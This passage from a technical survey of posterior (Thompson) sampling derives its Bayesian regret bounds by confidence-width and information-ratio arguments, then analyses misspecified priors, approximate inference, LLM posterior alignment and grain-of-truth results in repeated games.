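$$\mathbb{E}_t[f(A^{\star}) - f(A_t)] = \mathbb{E}_t[U_t(A_t) - f(A_t)] + \mathbb{E}_t[f(A^{\star}) - U_t(A^{\star})].$$

Let $U_t$ be an upper confidence bound, meaning a value that is above the arm's true mean with high probability. The last term is then rarely positive. The remaining gap, between the score and the true mean of the arm that the learner pulled, shrinks as the learner gathers data on that arm.

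Upper-confidence-bound (UCB) algorithms always play the arm with the highest $U_t$. Their regret satisfies a similar split, but as an inequality, because the highest $U_t$ is at least the $U_t$ of the best arm. Since $U_t$ determines which arms these algorithms play, a badly designed bound raises their regret. Posterior sampling never computes $U_t$, so its regret satisfies the split for every possible choice of $U_t$, including the tightest one, even if nobody has found it. Russo and Van Roy think this is probably the main reason posterior sampling did much better than several UCB algorithms in their simulations.

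Posterior sampling can also be easier to compute. If rewards are linear and linear inequalities define the set of actions, it solves one linear program per round. Maximizing an upper confidence bound over the same set can be NP-hard.

### From confidence widths to √(KT)

Suppose there are K arms with rewards between 0 and 1. After n pulls of an arm, its average reward typically differs from its true mean by an amount of order 1/√n. Russo and Van Roy use the interval

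$$\text{average reward} \pm \sqrt{\frac{2 + 6\log T}{n}},$$

where log is the natural logarithm. For each arm, the probability that the true mean ever leaves the interval during the T rounds is at most 1/T. Such a failure can cost at most T, so the K arms together add at most K to the Bayesian regret.

When all the intervals hold, the regret terms for a round add up to at most the width of the interval of the arm that the learner pulled. The proof therefore has to add up these widths. Over the N pulls of a single arm,

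$$\sum_{j=1}^{N} \frac{1}{\sqrt{j}} \le 2\sqrt{N}.$$

The sum is at most 20 for 100 pulls and 200 for 10,000 pulls, so the average width keeps falling. If $N_a$ is the number of pulls of arm a, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality then gives

$$\sum_a \sqrt{N_a} \le \sqrt{K \sum_a N_a} = \sqrt{KT}.$$

The two sides are equal when the learner pulls every arm equally often. Since the first pull of each arm has no earlier data behind it, the proof adds up to 1 per arm for those pulls. The result is

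$$\text{Bayesian regret} \le 2\min\{K,T\} + 4\sqrt{KT(2 + 6\log T)}.$$

The bound holds for any prior, including priors under which one arm's reward gives information about another's. With ten arms, it exceeds T until about 9,100 rounds have passed. At 10,000 rounds it is about 9,592, which is barely informative because regret cannot exceed 10,000. In their information-theoretic paper, Russo and Van Roy report that Bubeck and Liu reduced the bound to 14√(KT), or about 4,427 in this example, by refining the confidence-bound analysis.

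A bound that grows with √K is little use when there are thousands of related actions. In a linear bandit, each action has d known features, and its mean reward is a weighted sum of them with unknown weights. One pull provides information about every action with overlapping features. Russo and Van Roy introduce the eluder dimension, which measures how strongly the rewards of different actions depend on one another. For linear bandits, using it gives a bound of order d√T log T, regardless of the number of actions.

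### Markov decision processes

In an MDP, the learner has to find a good policy, not just a good action. *(More) Efficient Reinforcement Learning via Posterior Sampling* (Osband, Russo and Van Roy, 2013) considers play in episodes of $H$ steps. At the start of episode $k$, the algorithm, PSRL, draws one MDP $M_k$ from the posterior, computes the optimal policy $\mu_k$ for that MDP, and follows it until the episode ends.

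Let $M^{\star}$ be the true MDP, $\mu^{\star}$ its optimal policy, and $V^{M}_{\mu}$ the expected reward of policy μ over an episode in M. At the start of the episode, $M_k$ and $M^{\star}$ have the same distribution, so the optimal value of one has the same expectation as the optimal value of the other. This turns the expected regret in an episode into

$$\mathbb{E}\left[V^{M^{\star}}_{\mu^{\star}} - V^{M^{\star}}_{\mu_k}\right] = \mathbb{E}\left[V^{M_k}_{\mu_k} - V^{M^{\star}}_{\mu_k}\right].$$

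The right-hand side is the difference between what $\mu_k$ would earn in the sampled MDP and what it earns in the true one, so the unknown policy $\mu^{\star}$ no longer appears. According to *Posterior Sampling for Reinforcement Learning Without Episodes* (2016), most papers that bound the Bayesian regret of PSRL begin with this step.

The proof then expands the difference one step at a time. At each state the learner visits, the sampled MDP may have the wrong immediate reward or the wrong probabilities for the next state. An error in these probabilities can add up to H to the difference, where H is the maximum total reward in an episode.

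These prediction errors shrink as the learner repeats the same action in the same state. After n visits, the error in the next-state probabilities is of order √(S/n), where S is the number of states, because there are S probabilities to estimate. With A actions, there are SA state-action pairs. Summing 1/√n over the visits to all of these pairs gives a total of order √(SAT), where T is the total number of steps over all episodes. Multiplying by H and by the √S from the estimation error gives a Bayesian regret of order $HS\sqrt{AT}$, up to logarithms.

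The constants are large here too. The explicit form of the bound is

$$HS\sqrt{30\,AT\log(SAT)}.$$

Osband and colleagues tested PSRL on RiverSwim, a chain of six states in which the learner has to swim against a current to reach a large reward. With two actions and episodes of 20 steps, the bound is about 318,000 after 10,000 steps, and it stays above T until about 16.5 million steps. In the simulations, PSRL's regret after 10,000 steps was about 69, compared with 1,260 for UCRL2, an optimistic algorithm with a similar bound. The simulated results come from one environment and are not averages over the prior, but the bound is clearly not a useful estimate of regret in practice.

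Osband and Van Roy (2016), in *Why is Posterior Sampling Better than Optimism for Reinforcement Learning?*, explain where one factor of √S comes from. Suppose a policy's value depends on S quantities that the learner estimates separately. Some estimates will be too high and others too low, so the errors partly cancel. But an analysis that uses a separate confidence interval for each quantity must allow for all of them being at their most optimistic limits together, which overstates the total error by a factor of about √S. An optimistic algorithm that plans with these intervals acts on the exaggerated values. Posterior sampling draws all the quantities jointly, so it rarely draws such an extreme combination.

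Osband and Van Roy avoid this loss and so reduce the bound to order $H\sqrt{SAT}$, a tenfold improvement when there are 100 states. They also prove that if the standard kind of proof gives an optimistic algorithm a regret bound f, then the Bayesian regret of PSRL is at most 2f + 2, even if the optimistic algorithm is too slow to run.

Osband and Van Roy conjectured that the true rate for PSRL is $\sqrt{HSAT}$ and that no analysis could improve on it. Later proofs of sharper rates assumed particular structure in the prior, which left open whether PSRL needs that structure. *Minimax-Optimality of Posterior Sampling for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that plain PSRL achieves the best possible leading rate under any prior, even one that correlates all the rewards and transition probabilities. Such correlations arise, for example, in a building where finding one locked door makes it more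 likely that the others are locked.

Some newer algorithms change what the learner samples. *Q-learning with Posterior Sampling* (2025) applies posterior sampling to Q-learning, which estimates the long-run value of each action directly, without building a model of the environment. The algorithm has regret of order $H^2\sqrt{SAT}$, up to logarithmic factors. A simpler version that uses one sample per update did better in experiments but is much harder to analyze. Other variants combine posterior sampling with optimism to obtain worst-case guarantees, and *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (2026) lists several.

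### Regret and information

Russo and Van Roy developed a different proof that needs no confidence intervals. It measures the learner's uncertainty about the best action by its entropy. For a quantity X that takes the value x with probability p(x), the entropy is

$$H(X) = -\sum_x p(x)\log p(x).$$

Entropy is zero when X is certain and largest when all its values are equally likely. With ten equally likely arms, the entropy of the best arm is log 10, or about 2.30. (The letter H with an argument stands for entropy, and on its own for the length of an episode.)

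The mutual information between X and Y is the average amount by which observing Y reduces the entropy of X:

$$I(X;Y) = H(X) - H(X \mid Y).$$

Let $\Delta_t$ be the learner's expected regret in round t given the history. Let $I_t$ be the mutual information, also given the history, between the best action and what happens in that round, meaning the learner's action and the outcome it observes. The information ratio is

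$$\Gamma_t = \frac{\Delta_t^2}{I_t}.$$

When this ratio is small, the learner expects a large loss in a round only if it also expects to learn a lot about which action is best.

Suppose that $\Gamma_t$ is at most Γ in every round, whatever the history. Then $\Delta_t^2 \le \Gamma I_t$. According to the chain rule for mutual information, the information from successive rounds adds up to the information in the whole history. The history cannot remove more uncertainty than the learner had at the start, so

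$$\mathbb{E}\sum_{t=1}^{T} I_t = H(A^{\star}) - H(A^{\star} \mid \text{history}) \le H(A^{\star}).$$

It follows that the squared regrets have a fixed budget:

$$\mathbb{E}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \Delta_t^2 \le \Gamma H(A^{\star}).$$

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the sum of T numbers is at most √T times the square root of the sum of their squares. This gives the bound

$$\text{Bayesian regret} = \mathbb{E}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \Delta_t \le \sqrt{T\,\mathbb{E}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \Delta_t^2} \le \sqrt{\Gamma H(A^{\star})\,T}.$$

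The proof works for any algorithm with a bounded information ratio, and T enters only in the last step. *A Broader View of Thompson Sampling* (2025) gives a bound for play that never ends. With K arms and reward noise whose tails are no heavier than those of a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, the squared regrets of posterior sampling add up to at most $2K\sigma^2 H(A^{\star})$. Rewards between 0 and 1 meet this condition with σ = 1/2, so for ten arms that are equally likely to be best, the bound is about 11.5. The learner's expected regret can therefore exceed 0.1 in at most about 1,150 rounds on average, however long it plays.

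The earlier example, with a known arm that pays 0.5 and an unknown arm that pays either 0.9 or 0.1, shows how loose the last step can be. Posterior sampling plays each arm with probability 1/2 until it has tried the unknown arm, and its expected regret is 0.2 a round during that time. The probability that it still hasn't tried the unknown arm halves with each round, so its total expected regret over a long run is 0.2 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + …) = 0.4, twice the minimum Bayesian regret.

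In each of these rounds, the learner has a 50% chance of removing all its uncertainty, which is log 2. The information ratio is therefore 0.2² / (0.5 log 2), or about 0.115. The bound becomes √(0.08T), which is about 2.8 for 100 rounds and 28 for 10,000. It keeps growing even though regret stops growing almost at once. This is because Cauchy–Schwarz is tight only when the regret is the same in every round.

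### Bounding the information ratio

To apply the bound, one needs a value for Γ. For posterior sampling, the matching probabilities of $A_t$ and $A^{\star}$ provide one. Let p(a) be the posterior probability that arm a is best, which is also the probability that the learner plays it. Let g(a,b) be the change in the expected reward of arm a on learning that arm b is best. The expected regret in the round is then

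$$\Delta_t = \sum_a p(a)\,g(a,a).$$

The information gain has a similar form. Let D(a,b) be the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how different two distributions are, between the outcomes of arm a with and without the knowledge that b is best. Then

$$I_t = \sum_a \sum_b p(a)\,p(b)\,D(a,b).$$

Pinsker's inequality connects the two. If rewards vary by at most 1, then $g(a,b)^2 \le D(a,b)/2$, so news that changes an arm's expected reward must also change the distribution of what the learner observes. Together with Cauchy–Schwarz over the K arms, this gives

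$$\Delta_t^2 \le K\sum_a p(a)^2 g(a,a)^2 \le \frac{K}{2}\sum_a p(a)^2 D(a,a) \le \frac{K}{2}\,I_t.$$

So Γ is at most K/2. The last inequality discards every term in which a and b differ. These terms measure how much information one arm's outcome provides about whether another arm is best. They matter most when actions are related, and Russo and Van Roy prove smaller bounds on Γ for several such problems.

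With full feedback, where the learner sees in every round what each action would have earned, Γ is at most 1/2. In a linear bandit with d features, Γ is at most d/2, because the matrix of changes g(a,b), suitably weighted, has rank at most d. Γ can be smaller still if the learner sees the parts of its reward. Suppose the learner funds m of d projects and its reward is their average result. If it sees each result separately, and the results are independent given the history, Γ is at most d/(2m²).

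The next table gives the resulting bounds for 10,000 rounds.

| Problem with ten actions | Γ | Entropy of the best action | Bound on Bayesian regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full feedback, all actions equally likely to be best | 0.5 | 2.30 | 107 |
| Linear bandit with three features, all equally likely | 1.5 | 2.30 | 186 |
| Ordinary bandit, all equally likely | 5 | 2.30 | 339 |
| Ordinary bandit, one arm best with probability 0.91, the others 0.01 each | 5 | 0.50 | 158 |

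In the ordinary bandit with a uniform prior, the bound of 339 means that the average loss is at most 0.034 a round. The bound from confidence widths is 9,592, which is 28 times larger.

The last row shows how prior knowledge lowers the bound. The bound is less than half as large when the learner is fairly sure which arm is best, and zero when the learner is certain. In *On Bits and Bandits*, Shufaro, Merlis and colleagues (2024) prove a lower bound that also grows with the square root of the entropy, so some dependence on entropy is unavoidable. They also show that if posterior sampling gathers R bits about the best arm over the whole run, its regret is at most of order log K · √(KT/R), so gathering four times as many bits halves this bound.

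### Very many actions

If n actions are equally likely to be best, the entropy is log n, so the bound grows without limit as n increases. *Time-Sensitive Bandit Learning and Satisficing Thompson Sampling* (Russo, Tse and Van Roy, 2017) gives the example of a linear bandit whose actions are n directions spread evenly around a sphere. When n is large, finding the exact best direction takes a lot of information, but neighboring directions earn almost the same reward, so the learner needs much less to find one that is nearly best.

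In *An Information-Theoretic Analysis for Thompson Sampling with Many Actions*, Dong and Van Roy (2018) turn this observation into a proof. They divide the possible environments into cells so that the best action for one environment loses at most ε in any other environment in the same cell. The learning target is now ψ, the cell that contains the true environment, and its entropy is at most the logarithm of the number of cells.

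The learner still runs ordinary posterior sampling, which takes no account of cells. For each round, Dong and Van Roy therefore construct an imaginary version of the algorithm that samples only from a compressed set of environments. They choose this set so that the real regret in the round exceeds the imaginary regret by at most ε. The imaginary version also gains no more information about ψ than the real algorithm does. Applying the earlier argument to the imaginary version gives

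$$\text{Bayesian regret} \le \sqrt{\Gamma\, I(\theta;\psi)\,T} + \varepsilon T,$$

where Γ is now a limit on the imaginary version's information ratio.

Smaller cells reduce the second term but give the learner more to find out. In a linear bandit whose feature and weight vectors have length at most 1, $(1/\varepsilon + 1)^d$ cells are enough, and Γ is at most d/2. Setting ε = d/√(2T) balances the terms and leads to the bound

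$$d\sqrt{T\log\left(3 + \frac{3\sqrt{2T}}{d}\right)}.$$

With two features and 10,000 rounds, this choice makes ε about 0.014 and requires about 5,100 cells. The first term is 292 and the second 141, for a total of about 434. The formula gives a slightly larger value, 464. This compressed bound is the same for any number of directions. The entropy bound for the same problem is 263 with a thousand equally likely directions, exceeds 434 above about 150 million, and is infinite when the learner can choose any point on the circle.

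Dong and Van Roy also apply the method to logistic bandits, where each reward is 0 or 1. Earlier bounds grew without limit as outcomes became more predictable, even though learning should get easier. Dong and Van Roy's bound decreases, but it depends on a conjecture about the information ratio that they support only with computations.

Gouverneur, Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues (2025) extend the analysis of compressed targets to continuous sets of actions in *An Information-Theoretic Analysis of Thompson Sampling with Infinite Action Spaces*. They derive an explicit bound for Lipschitz rewards, where the expected rewards of two actions differ by at most a constant times the distance between the actions.

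*Contextual Thompson Sampling via Generation of Missing Data* (2025) bounds regret in contextual bandits without using cells. In a contextual bandit, the learner sees a context, such as a patient's records, before each choice, and a policy assigns an action to every possible context. There may be infinitely many policies, but two that agree on all T contexts that occur are equivalent when computing regret. The analysis therefore uses the entropy of the best policy's actions on those contexts. It bounds this entropy with the VC dimension, a measure of how many patterns of choices a class of policies can produce. With two actions and VC dimension v, the number of patterns grows roughly as $T^v$, so the entropy is at most of order v log T.

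For nonlinear problems, bounding the information ratio is often the hard part. *Thompson Sampling for Non-Monotone Convex Ridge Bandits* (2026) does this for bandits in which the outcome is determined by a convex function of one weighted sum of the action's coordinates. The proof shows that, in dimension d, any collection of more than 4(d+1)² candidate functions that satisfies certain conditions contains an informative pair. Playing the best action for one function in the pair gives a result noticeably different from the average prediction if the other function is the true one. Posterior sampling therefore gains enough information from poor actions to keep regret polynomial in the dimension, even if the function is not monotone.

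In all these problems, the analysis changes but the algorithm stays the same. Russo and colleagues also describe a case in which the algorithm itself fails. There are infinitely many arms, and each gives a fixed reward, drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. The best possible reward is 1, but no arm the learner has tried will give exactly 1, so every sampled environment contains a better arm among the untried ones. Posterior sampling therefore never plays the same arm twice, and its regret averages 1/2 per round forever.

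Their alternative, satisficing Thompson sampling, also draws an environment in each round. But if any arms it has already tried are within ε of the best arm in that environment, it plays the one it tried first. In this example, it stops searching once it finds an arm that pays at least 1 − ε.

Russo and colleagues compare the algorithms by discounted regret, which multiplies the loss in round t by $\gamma^t$. Posterior sampling has discounted regret 1/(2(1−γ)), while the satisficing version with ε = √(1−γ) has at most 1/√(1−γ). With γ = 0.99, the first is 50 and the second is at most 10. The paper's general bound again has one term for settling for less than the best action and one for the loss incurred while finding an acceptable action.

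### What the constants hide

The confidence-width bound is the same for every prior, so it cannot reflect what the learner knows at the start. A learner that is correctly certain which of ten arms is best has no regret, but its bound for 10,000 rounds is still 9,592. Part of this figure comes from requiring the intervals to hold in all T rounds at once, which puts log T under the square root.

The information bound depends on how uncertain the learner is about which arm is best, but not on how much reward it loses by playing a worse one. Suppose the learner knows that the mean rewards of ten arms all lie within 0.01 of each other. Its regret over 10,000 rounds is then at most 100, whichever arms it plays. But if each arm is equally likely to be best, the general bound is still 339.

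The bound also contains a factor of √(log K) when all K arms are equally likely to be best, because Γ is K/2 and the entropy is log K. Devraj, Van Roy and Xu (2021), in *A Bit Better?*, examine whether this factor is necessary. They consider K arms, one of which pays a prize with probability p + ε and the rest with probability p. For suitable values of p and small ε, every algorithm has an information ratio of at least K/20 in some round. A proof that multiplies the largest ratio by the entropy therefore cannot remove the logarithm.

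Measuring uncertainty with Tsallis entropy, which uses the square roots of the probabilities in place of their logarithms, removes the logarithmic factor. Devraj and colleagues report that this gives a bound of √(2KT) for posterior sampling. For ten arms and 10,000 rounds, the bound is 447, compared with 339 using Shannon entropy. The Tsallis bound is lower only when there are more than about 55 arms.

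Another approach keeps ordinary entropy and tracks how the ratio changes over time. For the same family of problems, Devraj and colleagues show that the ratio of posterior sampling is at most 8 with a probability that approaches 1 as play continues. This yields a bound of 6√(2KT), again without the logarithm, so it grows more slowly with the number of arms than the standard bound. Because its constant is larger, it is about 2,683 for ten arms and 10,000 rounds, and it would beat the standard bound only with more than $e^{144}$ arms.

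Devraj and colleagues then checked whether the choice of entropy affects performance. They simulated information-directed sampling, an algorithm that chooses its action probabilities to minimize the information ratio, with each kind of entropy. For 100 arms and two million rounds, the bounds differ by about 1,500, but the simulated regrets differed only within statistical error. Both versions had lower regret than posterior sampling. In the simulations, the average information ratio started close to its theoretical maximum and then fell steadily, whereas the bounds use the maximum for every round.

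## Assumptions about the learner's beliefs

The identity behind posterior sampling requires a correct prior and exact updating. A learner with a very vague prior can satisfy both conditions, as long as environments occur with the frequencies the prior assigns them.

If the prior is wrong, the two sides of the identity are no longer equal. In the earlier example, the arms had scores of 0.8 and 0.9, and the learner gave them probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3 of being best. If each arm is actually best half of the time, the best arm's expected score is 0.85, but the expected score of the arm the learner plays is still 0.83. The difference adds 0.02 to the bound on regret in that round, and the proof does not guarantee that this extra term shrinks.

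Work on games often also assumes that the players share a prior. Xie and colleagues, for example, assume that each agent forms beliefs about the others' types from a common prior and its own observations. Bayesian regret averages over a single distribution of games, so if two players start from different priors, at most one prior can be correct. The two-sided bound for self-play in zero-sum games combines a guarantee for each player, so both players need the correct prior if they use posterior sampling.

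If the prior is correct, a learner that is certain which arm is best must be right, so its Bayesian regret is zero. Liu and Li (2015) point out in *On the Prior Sensitivity of Thompson Sampling* that this makes it unclear what a "good" prior would be. Comparing priors requires letting the learner's prior differ from the truth.

### When the prior is wrong

Simchowitz, Tosh and colleagues (2021), in *Bayesian decision-making under misspecified priors with applications to meta-learning*, compare posterior sampling under the correct prior with posterior sampling under a wrong one. They measure the error in the prior by its total variation distance ε from the correct prior, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two priors give to any event. If the arms' mean rewards differ by at most B, then over T rounds

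$$|\text{reward with correct prior} - \text{reward with wrong prior}| \le 2T^2\varepsilon B.$$

The proof follows the error through the learner's decisions:

1. After any number of rounds, the two posteriors differ by at most 2ε on average.
2. Posterior sampling chooses its action from a single draw, so its action probabilities in each round also differ by at most 2ε on average.
3. Over T rounds, these differences add up to at most 2Tε, which limits how much the probabilities of whole histories can differ.
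4. A different history can cost at most B in each of the T rounds, or BT in total.

The benchmark is the same under both priors, so the bound also limits the increase in Bayesian regret. With ten equally likely arms and 10,000 rounds, the information bound was 339. A prior error of one in a million can add 200 to it. An error above 1 in 20,000 makes the additional term exceed 10,000, which is more than the learner could lose. The bound stays of order √T only if the error in the prior shrinks in proportion to $T^{-3/2}$.

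Simchowitz and colleagues prove that the loss can reach about $T^2\varepsilon/2$, so the upper bound is within a factor of four of the worst case. Their example has far more arms than rounds and a prior error far smaller than 1/T. It therefore does not show that a learner with ten arms would lose this much over 10,000 rounds.

The result extends to any algorithm whose action probabilities change by at most n times the change in its posterior, with an extra factor of n in the bound. One such algorithm draws n environments and plays the action with the highest value in any of them. Some algorithms have no such limit. For example, if a learner plays a certain arm whenever its prior gives that arm any chance of being best, a tiny change in the prior can change every action. The proof does not use the structure of a bandit, so the same bound holds in much more general decision problems, including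 those with hidden states.

A learner that faces many related tasks can estimate the prior from earlier ones. For two common families of priors, Simchowitz and colleagues show that the number of tasks needed for an error of ε grows as 1/ε². In their simulations, each task had ten rounds and six arms, which formed two groups with correlated rewards. After 5,000 tasks of exploration, a learner that had estimated the means and the correlations did about as well as one given the correct prior. A learner that estimated only the means leveled off at a much lower reward.

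A poor prior matters less over long runs if it gives the truth some probability. Liu and Li study posterior sampling with two actions and two possible environments, where the true environment has prior probability p. Regret in that environment over T rounds is at most of order √(T/p) when p is small and √((1−p)T) when p is close to 1. Both rates are the best possible for posterior sampling in the worst case. Ignoring constants, the bounds over 10,000 rounds are about 1,414 for p = 0.005 and 10 for p = 0.99. The upper bounds assume that a single observation can change the relative probability of the two environments by only a limited factor.

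The lower bound for small p, the probability that the learner initially gives the true environment, uses two arms. The first gives a prize half of the time in both environments, so pulling it provides no information about which one is true. The second is slightly better than the first in the true environment and slightly worse in the false one. At first, the learner pulls the second arm in only a fraction p of rounds, so it learns slowly.

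The proof of the upper bounds uses the fact that the expected inverse of the posterior probability of the true environment stays constant. Suppose the earlier arm gives a prize either 90% or 10% of the time, with equal prior probability, and the true rate is 90%. The inverse starts at 2. After one pull, it is 1/0.9 with probability 0.9 and 1/0.1 with probability 0.1, so its expected value is still 2. So the posterior probability of the truth falls to a tenth of its starting value or lower with probability at most 0.1, however long the learner plays.

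If the true environment has prior probability zero, Bayes' rule keeps it at zero. Suppose a learner knows that one arm has a mean reward of 0.5 and is certain that the other's is 0.1, when it is actually 0.9. The learner will never try the second arm, so it loses an average of 0.4 per round forever. Liu and Li note that regret can also be linear in the worst case under a continuous prior, unless similar environments produce similar rewards.

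*Convergence Rates of Posterior Distributions in Markov Decision Process* (Li and Laber, 2019) assumes that the learner's prior puts enough probability close to the truth, rather than positive probability on the truth itself. Its result for continuing tasks also requires the learner to keep returning to every combination of state and action. To ensure this, its version of posterior sampling sometimes picks an action at random. When the best action in each state is better than the others by a fixed margin, the number of wrong actions grows slightly faster than the number of random ones. The paper also extends its results on the posterior to Markov games.

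### Exact posterior alignment

For an agent built from a language model, nobody writes down a prior or computes a posterior. Liu and colleagues therefore assume that the model's predictions match those of a Bayesian learner, which they call posterior alignment. For every data set D in the model's context, every state s and every action a,

$$P^{\text{LLM}}(s', r \mid D, s, a) = P_{\text{post}}(s', r \mid D, s, a),$$

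where s′ is the next state and r the reward. The right-hand side averages the predictions of all possible environments, weighted by their posterior probabilities. In the example with prize rates of 90% and 10%, the posterior probability of the higher rate is 0.9 after one prize. An aligned model must therefore predict another prize with probability 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82.

Liu and colleagues support the assumption with research on how language models learn from examples in their context and with their own experiments. In one, GPT-4 learned to find the best of 100 arms from six examples of related problems. In another, Llama 2 became more accurate at tasks such as naming capital cities when given more examples. These experiments show that predictions improve with data, but the assumption is much stronger because it requires the predictions to equal the posterior's for every possible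 data set. Liu and colleagues also describe a weaker version, in which the model is the best statistical fit to pretraining data that cover all cases evenly. This version adds an error term to their regret bound.

Even exact alignment does not ensure that a learner explores. Suppose the known arm always gives a reward of 0.5, and the unknown arm gives either 0.9 every round, with probability 0.095, or 0.1 every round. The correct average prediction for the unknown arm is 0.095 × 0.9 + 0.905 × 0.1 = 0.176. A learner that treats this average as the arm's reward always plays the known arm and never finds out what the unknown arm gives. If the unknown arm gives 0.9, the learner loses 0.4 a round, so its Bayesian regret over 10,000 rounds is 0.095 × 0.4 × 10,000 = 380.

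The basic algorithm of Liu and colleagues plans with average predictions in this way, so its bound also needs concentrability, an assumption about the environment that rules out this example. Two other versions do not need it. One adds a bonus for actions that would provide information, and the other assumes that the model can produce a random draw from the posterior instead of an average.

Liu and colleagues suggest approximating such draws with the bootstrap, which repeatedly resamples the agent's own data and uses the model to make a new prediction from each resample. They note that the bootstrap matches the posterior with enough data. In the two-arm example, though, a learner that has pulled only the known arm can resample only that arm's data. Every resample gives the same prediction, 0.176, and the learner never tries the unknown arm.

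### Approximate alignment

Xie and colleagues consider exact alignment impractical and allow an error. Their assumption uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between a belief Q and the posterior P:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(Q \,\|\, P) = \sum_x Q(x)\log\frac{Q(x)}{P(x)} \le \varepsilon.$$

Here ε is a constant that need not shrink as data arrive. The exact version uses a posterior over rewards and next states, but the version of Xie and colleagues uses one over "group information", a summary that a coordinating language model builds from the agents' beliefs. The coordinator determines this posterior, so an agent could match it perfectly and still be wrong about the environment.

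In the two-arm example, a constant error allows the learner to rule out the unknown arm being best, even if P is the correct posterior. The posterior gives this possibility probability 0.095. If the learner's belief gives it probability zero, the divergence is log(1/0.905), or just under 0.1, so the belief satisfies the assumption with ε = 0.1.

Posterior sampling from this belief never tries the unknown arm. The known arm's reward provides no information, so the belief stays the same and satisfies the assumption in every round. When the unknown arm is the better one, the learner loses 0.4 a round, or 4,000 over 10,000 rounds. Averaged over the prior, the learner's regret is again 380, and it grows linearly with the number of rounds. Sampling from the exact posterior would have a Bayesian regret of about 0.72 over the same period, because it would soon try the unknown arm and then keep playing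 the better one.

The result would change if the permitted error shrank over time. With a limit of 1/t in round t, the belief could put zero weight on the unknown arm for only the first ten rounds. After that, the weight would have to be positive, and it would approach 0.095 as the limit fell.

### Reversing the divergence

KL divergence is not symmetric. If the limit applies to $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \,\|\, Q)$ instead, the learner can no longer ignore the unknown arm, because the divergence is infinite when Q assigns zero probability to an event that has positive probability under P. In the example, the learner must assign a probability of at least about 0.015 to the unknown arm being best, so it will eventually try that arm.

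After that trial, the posterior gives the better arm probability 1 of being best. But the learner's belief may still give the worse arm probability 0.095, since the divergence is again log(1/0.905). The learner then plays the worse arm in 9.5% of later rounds and loses 0.4 each time. Over 10,000 rounds it loses about 380, whichever arm is better.

| | Limit on $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\text{belief}\,\|\,\text{posterior})$ | Limit on $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\text{posterior}\,\|\,\text{belief})$ |
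|---|---|---|
| Ignoring an arm that is best with probability 0.095 | Allowed | Not allowed |
| Giving probability 0.095 to an arm already shown to be worse | Not allowed | Allowed |
| Possible Bayesian regret over 10,000 rounds, with ε = 0.1 | About 380 | About 380 |
| Effect of a forced trial of each arm | Stops the loss | Does not stop the loss |

*Thompson Sampling with Approximate Inference* (Phan, Abbasi-Yadkori and Domke, 2019) proves that both problems occur much more generally, with error measured by a family of divergences that includes both directions of KL. For any constant error, however small, there are priors and approximate posteriors within that error for which posterior sampling has linear Bayesian regret.

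With a limit on $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\text{belief}\,\|\,\text{posterior})$, the cause is too little exploration. The proof uses priors under which the reward of one arm provides no information about the difference between the two arms. With a limit on $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\text{posterior}\,\|\,\text{belief})$, the cause is too much exploration. If the two arms' mean rewards differ by Δ, the approximation can be chosen so that the loss is at least $\Delta(1-e^{-\varepsilon})$ per round. For Δ = 0.4 and ε = 0.1 this is 0.038, as in the example.

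These theorems show that a small error is not enough to guarantee sublinear regret, but not that every approximate method fails, since the proofs use approximations chosen to do as much damage as possible. Phan and colleagues also simulated two less contrived errors. Arm 1 had a mean reward of 0.6 and arm 2 a mean of 0.5, but the prior favored arm 2. One approximation made the posterior's standard deviations 4.5 times too large, and the other shrank them to 0.3 of their correct size. Over 100 rounds, both had higher regret than exact posterior sampling. With the first, the sampler kept exploring too much, and with the second, it mostly stayed with the worse arm.

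Choosing an arm at random now and then corrects too little exploration. Phan and colleagues prove that this makes regret sublinear if the chance of a random choice falls to zero slowly enough that every arm gets infinitely many trials. A chance of 1/t in round t is enough, and it produces only about ten random choices in 10,000 rounds. This works for any constant limit on $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\text{belief}\,\|\,\text{posterior})$, however large, because once the trials have led the posterior to put nearly all its probability on one arm being best, a belief that favoured another arm would have too large a divergence.

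The theorem gives no rate, so regret could still grow almost linearly. In the simulations, random choices lowered the regret of the narrow approximation but not of the wide one, which already explored too much. The 2022 paper *Optimal Regret Is Achievable with Bounded Approximate Inference Error* instead replaces posterior sampling with an enhanced Bayesian form of the upper-confidence-bound method.

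### Beliefs about other players

In a game, a player also needs beliefs about how the others will act. In a classic 1993 result, the game theorists Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer considered players who repeat a known game forever. Suppose each player gives positive prior probability to the strategies that the others actually use, a condition called a grain of truth. If each player also acts optimally given its beliefs, play converges to an ε-Nash equilibrium, in which no player can gain more than ε by changing its strategy.

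The condition is hard to satisfy because it is circular. Each player's optimal strategy depends on its beliefs about the others, and those beliefs must include the others' optimal strategies, which depend on their own beliefs. Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016), in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem*, give an example for the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Each possible strategy cooperates until a certain round, or until the opponent defects, and then defects forever. The best reply to any mixture of these strategies is another strategy of the same kind, so players who consider only these strategies have a grain of truth. If the players also consider tit-for-tat, which copies the opponent's last move, the best reply is no longer among the strategies they consider.

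John Nachbar, in 1997 and 2005, and Dean Foster and Peyton Young, in 2001, proved that a set of strategies cannot allow a grain of truth if it has certain combinations of properties. In matching pennies, for example, suppose neither player randomizes. If each gave the other's strategy positive probability, both would eventually predict the other's moves almost perfectly and choose the winning reply. They cannot both win the same round, so at least one player must be using a strategy that the other had ruled out.

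Leike and colleagues avoid the contradiction with a reflective oracle, a theoretical device that answers whether a given program will output 1 with probability above some threshold, even if the program itself consults the oracle. Suppose a program asks whether it is more likely to output 1 or 0 and then does the opposite. Any definite answer would be wrong, so the oracle gives each answer with equal probability, and the program outputs 1 half of the time. The same kind of randomness resolves matching pennies.

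Leike and colleagues use a reflective oracle to construct a set of strategies that contains every computable strategy and the optimal strategies for a wide range of priors over the set. According to *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), a Bayesian agent with such a prior has a grain of truth even when the other agents are equally powerful Bayesians. A program can approximate a reflective oracle ever more closely but can't compute one exactly, and there is no way to know when the approximation is good enough.

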